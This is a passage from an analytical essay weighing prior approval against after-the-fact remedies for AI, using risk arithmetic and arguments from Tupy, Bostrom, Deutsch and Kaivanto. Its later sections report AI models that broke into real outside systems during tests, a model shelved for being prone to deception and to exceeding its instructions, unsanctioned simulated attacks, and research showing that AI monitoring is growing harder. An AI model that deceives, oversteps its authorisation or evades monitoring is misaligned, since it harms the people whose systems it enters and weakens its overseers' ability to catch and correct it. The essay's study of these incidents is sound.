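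To compare the two, suppose that a good chatbot would save 800 lives a year and a bad one would cost 800. Let *p* be the probability that it is bad, *A* the number of years that approval takes, and *D* the number of years before someone discovers that a bad chatbot is killing people and withdraws it. Assume also that the trial always gives the right answer. Immediate release then saves 800 × *A* lives if the chatbot is good and costs 800 × *D* if it is bad, so it is better on average when

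(1 − *p*) × *A* > *p* × *D*, or equivalently *p* < *A* ÷ (*A* + *D*)

If approval takes two years and discovering harm takes one, the company should release the chatbot unless the chance that it is bad exceeds two in three. If discovering harm takes eight years, the limit falls to one in five. These numbers are invented, but they show that after-the-fact remedies depend heavily on how quickly people notice harm. Bad medical advice could be hard to notice, because the victims are scattered among many users and would often have been ill anyway.

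A government could speed up discovery by making the company keep records and report suspected deaths. Tupy's premises seem to allow this, provided the benefits justify the paperwork, because the company wouldn't need permission to release anything.

Medicine also complicates the appeal to existing law, because that law already includes prior approval. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews much diagnostic software before it reaches patients. A general-purpose chatbot whose maker says it isn't for medical use usually escapes that review, even though people ask it about their symptoms. Someone who wants to leave the law as it is therefore accepts prior approval for some medical AI but not for other systems that do nearly the same thing.

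### The proposals of late 2026

The most restrictive American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and Congress has not passed. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Nearly all of it conflicts with Tupy's premises, since it would forbid a whole line of invention and set up a bureaucracy to enforce the ban. Reason attacked the bill in November, warning in its headline that it would criminalise today's AI.

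Amodei proposes something narrower in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law requiring companies that build frontier models to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Tupy might accept the assessments and perhaps the testing as "sensible regulation", if someone showed they were worth the cost. He would probably reject the power to block training, because a company would then need the government's consent to try something new.

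Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is meant to restrain. The Cato Institute essayist says this could happen in AI because large companies lobby for rules whose compliance costs they can easily absorb and their smaller rivals can't. A $10 million audit would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company that brings in $10 billion, but all of it at one that brings in $10 million. The essayist adds that rules based on a model's size or computing power inherently favour the large companies.

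The essayist is too sweeping on that last point. A rule that applies only above a certain size exempts small companies, and Amodei's would cover only frontier developers, including his own company. The charge is stronger for a mid-sized company, which would become subject to the rules just as it grew large enough to threaten the leaders. Companies that oppose regulation have a commercial interest, as Amodei does. His is a good reason to examine where the plan sets its threshold, but it doesn't show whether the tests would prevent harm.

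The White House has so far relied on promises. Under a voluntary accord that Trump signed with the industry in September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The accord is compatible with Tupy's premises because nobody needs approval to build anything. But he distrusts officials and might still be uneasy, since a company that wants government contracts may not feel free to refuse a president. The Cato essayist, who prefers laws passed by Congress, might also be uneasy with the accord.

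In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan probably come closest to Tupy's outlook. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

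Tupy has praised similar reasoning about climate change. In *A Vindication of Bjorn Lomborg*, first published in Quillette in November 2025, he commends the Danish writer for treating global warming as one serious problem among many and ranking policies by their costs and benefits. Lomborg prefers innovation and adaptation to steep near-term cuts in emissions. Resilience resembles adaptation because it means preparing for harm from AI, for example by securing hospital computers against attack, instead of stopping the technology. Tupy might object to the institutional reforms Kapoor and his co-authors also want if those meant larger agencies. But Lomborg ranks vaccination and basic education highly, and governments and donors largely pay for both, so the method Tupy admires can sometimes favour more public spending.

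## Whether the argument holds when a mistake cannot be corrected

Learning by trial and error requires people to notice an error, find its cause in time to stop it, and survive to try something else. People could learn this way from a bad medical chatbot, though slowly. Even if it killed 800 people a year for eight years, society could still withdraw it and write a better rule. The main objection to Tupy's position concerns *irreversible harm*, meaning damage so lasting or so large that society cannot learn from it and recover.

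Lawsuits become a weak deterrent well before a mistake is impossible to correct. A court can't take more from a company than it owns, so a firm worth $10 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage can lose at most 1% of that amount. Its owners therefore have too little reason to be careful, and a large enough catastrophe would leave no court to hear the case.

Tupy's record of falling time prices is good evidence that people correct the mistakes they live through, but it can't show that a catastrophe they couldn't correct is unlikely. Anyone who compiles such a record lives in a society that has survived so far, and would find a long run of improvement whether that survival was nearly certain or a matter of luck.

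### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the objection in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which Zimet (2026) quotes at length in *The AI Debate*. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn one yet. Bostrom agrees with Tupy about the past, calling the cumulative effect of invention overwhelmingly positive, but he thinks nobody can tell from that record what is left in the urn.

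Suppose each new invention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being black. The chance of surviving *n* draws is 0.999 to the power *n*, which is 90 percent after 100 draws and 37 percent after 1,000. A danger too small to worry about in one draw becomes likely over many, much as half a percentage point of growth adds up over a century.

This arithmetic doesn't support every kind of precaution. If people draw at half the speed and learn nothing, they reach the black ball after the same number of draws, only later. A delay makes them safer only if they use it to find out which balls are black, or to prepare for one.

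### Deutsch's reply

Saul Zimet's essay comparing AI's critics to Lovecraft appeared in Tupy's newsletter, Doomslayer, in June 2026. The argument is Zimet's, so Tupy may not agree with all of it. Zimet calls the mass death that some critics predict a real possibility. He says new knowledge will always carry some chance of mass destruction, because nobody can fully predict what a discovery will lead to without already having made it. But he considers this a danger of intelligence in general, and thinks giving up on new knowledge would be even deadlier.

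For this he relies on the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, who says that each white ball people take out also reduces the number of black ones. Knowledge protects people as well as endangering them. Deutsch points out that a winter night in Oxfordshire would kill someone without clothes or shelter, so people survive there mostly because of what others have built. Zimet adds the example of the asteroid that wiped out about 76 percent of species 66 million years ago. Those species had no defence against it, and humans have only recently begun to develop one.

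If Deutsch is right, survival becomes much more likely. If the chance of a black ball starts at 1 in 1,000, but each white ball lowers the chance on the next draw by 1 percent of its current value, the risks from all future draws add up to only about 10 percent, however long the drawing goes on. The chance of surviving 1,000 draws rises from 37 percent to about 90 percent.

But some beneficial technologies (white balls) also make dangerous ones (black balls) possible. Cheaper ways of making DNA help people who develop vaccines, but also people who want to build a virus. The order of discovery matters too, because a vaccine can't help people who die before it is available. Deutsch's reply works only if knowledge removes dangers faster than it creates them. Zimet's examples don't establish this, because nearly all of them are natural hazards that knowledge did not create.

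Natural hazards are also too rare to be a strong reason against a short delay. If an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes every 66 million years, postponing a defence by ten years adds a risk of about 1 in 6.6 million. Zimet's argument is much better against stopping for good, because a civilisation that stopped inventing for ever would eventually meet something it couldn't survive. His main target is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt and would have governments bomb a rogue data centre to enforce it.

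Zimet also suggests that an AI powerful enough to wipe people out would probably be a cure-all for other threats to humanity. That would be true if the AI did what people wanted, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how to make a superhuman system care about people. If they are right, the cure-all and the black ball could be the same invention. Zimet answers that any general intelligence should be able to know moral truths, if there are any. Perhaps it could, but it might not act on them, just as people often do things they know are wrong.

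### When a delay is worth its cost

Both sides can put their views into the same calculation. Let a good long-run future be worth 1,000 units, and let a delay to advanced AI cost 2 units in cures, products and income that arrive late. The delay lowers the chance of a permanent catastrophe from AI by *r*. It may also raise the chance of some other permanent catastrophe by *s*, for example because a pandemic strikes before AI has helped to develop a defence. Ignoring the small overlap between the two risks, the delay is worthwhile when

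1,000 × (*r* − *s*) > 2, or equivalently *r* > *s* + 0.002

If the delay adds no other risk, it has to cut AI risk by more than 0.2 percentage points. If it adds 0.3 points of other risk, it has to cut AI risk by about 0.5 points. These cuts are harder to achieve if the AI risk was small to begin with.

| Chance of AI catastrophe without the delay | Share of that risk the delay must remove |
|---|---|
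| 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.5% | All of it |
| 0.1% | Impossible |

To justify the delay, someone who puts the risk at 10 percent needs to believe only that the extra time removes a twentieth of that risk, which is a modest claim if researchers use the time well. Someone who puts it at 0.1 percent should reject the delay even if it made AI perfectly safe. These two people could disagree about the pause whether or not they share Tupy's views about markets.

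If the future is worth a million units instead of 1,000, the 2 units lost to delay barely affect the result, and the delay is worthwhile whenever *r* exceeds *s* by more than two in a million. Thierer's unseen costs then matter very little unless some of the lost products would have prevented another catastrophe. Deutsch's reply is therefore stronger than an appeal to lost growth, because it compares one permanent risk with another. But such high stakes also make the calculation easy to abuse, since a speculative *r* of one in 100,000 is enough to justify the delay and an equally speculative *s* is enough to rule it out.

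Nobody can measure either quantity to within half a percentage point. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra describes the science of losing control of AI as "nascent" at best. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the model to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks it is difficult to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months.

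### Precaution for catastrophes only

Cass Sunstein has defended two positions that bear on this question, and opponents of precaution usually need only the first. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including regulation. Keeping a drug off the market may let patients die of the disease, and closing a nuclear plant may mean burning more coal. The strong principle can't guide anyone on AI either, because it forbids both releasing a powerful model, which might be catastrophic, and blocking the model, which might have prevented a catastrophe.

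Sunstein's second position is a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks. When the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign reliable probabilities, he wants regulators to take special care to avoid it, while still counting what the precaution costs and what new dangers it creates. His own objection does not apply to this version because it covers few activities and weighs the risks of the precaution as well as those of the activity. It is close to the break-even calculation, but gives extra weight to the worst case when reliable probabilities are missing.

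The economist Kim Kaivanto reaches a similar compromise in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025). European industry groups have promoted the innovation principle since 2013. Its weak form requires only that lawmakers fully assess how a proposed rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that this is compatible with weak precaution because both require an honest account of two errors, blocking something useful and allowing something harmful. The strong forms conflict because each rules out any trade-off against one value. His example of a strong innovation principle comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that draws on Thierer's work. The foundation argues that speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits, a principle Kaivanto calls a mirror image of the most extreme precaution.

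His model comes from signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding whether a noisy signal means something. A regulator compares the expected loss from wrongly blocking an invention with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. When the loss from blocking is far smaller, the regulator should stop the invention at once. When it is far larger, the regulator should let the invention go ahead. In between, the best policy is an amber light, which means waiting and monitoring. The width of the amber range depends on how well current science can tell dangerous inventions from harmless ones.

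If science can't tell harmful cases from harmless ones at all, there is no amber range, and the regulator should choose the mistake with the lower expected loss. Using the earlier figures, suppose wrongly blocking an AI system means a loss of 2 units and wrongly allowing a catastrophic one means a loss of 1,000. At a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the expected losses are about 2 for blocking and 10 for allowing, so the regulator should block the system. At 0.1 percent, they are about 2 and 1, so the regulator should allow it. Kaivanto adds that people who have lost trust in the science are in the same position, whatever the experts know. Each group then follows its own estimate of the losses, and the public splits into those who want a ban and those who want no restriction, which looks a good deal like the argument about AI.

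He favours regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product for a limited time and on a limited scale while a regulator watches. The limits keep the harm from a mistake small enough for an amber light. Tupy's proposal to free part of the Northern Territory from federal rules is somewhat similar, though it would remove rules, whereas a sandbox adds supervision. Both depend on the experiment staying inside its boundary. Kaivanto considers the limits of sandboxes especially relevant to general-purpose AI.

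### Whether people notice AI's errors in time

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases from 2026 in which its Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems without authorisation during tests. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet.

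Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. That search missed a batch of transcripts. In August, the company found the fourth case, which dated from January, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a research group that evaluates the risks of AI models. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious, and notified everyone affected.

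Tupy's side can fairly call this trial and error, since the company found its mistakes, disclosed them and looked for more. But one mistake went unnoticed for about seven months, and it came to light only because outsiders had asked for records. That delay is tolerable when the damage is a break-in that the victim can repair, but it would be far too long for a harm that spread or that nobody could undo.

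Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. It lists as a limitation that the relevant abilities and tendencies of models "might change suddenly with scale". If they do, experience with weaker models would be a poor guide to stronger ones, and releasing weak systems first, as Bailey endorsed in 2023, would be less informative than he hoped.

METR reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but questioned the methods behind that conclusion. They were reassured mainly by the models' limited abilities, and less by Anthropic's safeguards. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal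 version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

A second review, which had much more access, shows how hard it can be to recognise a warning sign. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning that AI is taking over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. That is a legitimate commercial reason, but it means readers can't check most of the evidence and must rely on a small number of people to notice a problem.

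Faults may also become harder to notice. Developers often have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before release. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. After-the-fact remedies depend heavily on how quickly people discover a fault, and these findings suggest that discovery could take longer just as the possible harm grows. They do not show that a catastrophe is likely.

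### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI took a precaution of its own when it confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI held the model back because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more inclined to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. By cancelling the release, OpenAI gave up what people expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

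The precaution was limited. OpenAI kept selling its other models and said it would build later versions on the same base model while it worked on the faults.

Stopping a model before it has harmed the public can therefore be quick and fairly cheap, and it needn't end work on the technology. Tupy could welcome the example because OpenAI made the decision itself, and he could add that a company has a strong commercial reason to resume. But OpenAI's own tests had given it specific evidence of a fault, so the case is little help in judging precaution against dangers that tests don't reveal. And since the public never used the model, nobody knows whether the delay prevented any harm.

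Jasper Jackson, in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), argues that OpenAI was right to hold the model back but that a private company shouldn't make that decision. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models when they heard of the delay, and a competitor might have released a similar model anyway. OpenAI was less cautious earlier that month, when it launched GPT-6 Astra. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors, though it often seemed to know they were simulations. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

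One company's decision is weak evidence for or against prior approval. A regulator might have stopped GPT-6 Astra as well, or might hold back a safer successor for a year. A law that applied only at release would not have covered the break-ins by Claude, which happened during testing. To prevent those, the authorities would have to set rules for what companies do inside their own laboratories, which is more intrusive than checking a finished product.

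Governments sometimes end the pauses they start. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute halted its own highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of them. It tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing. But AISI had paused its own work and wanted to resume it. An official holding up someone else's model would be blamed if it did harm after release and would get little credit if it proved useful. A law allowing such holds would therefore need to set an expiry date for each one, after which the official had to produce new evidence or let the release go ahead.
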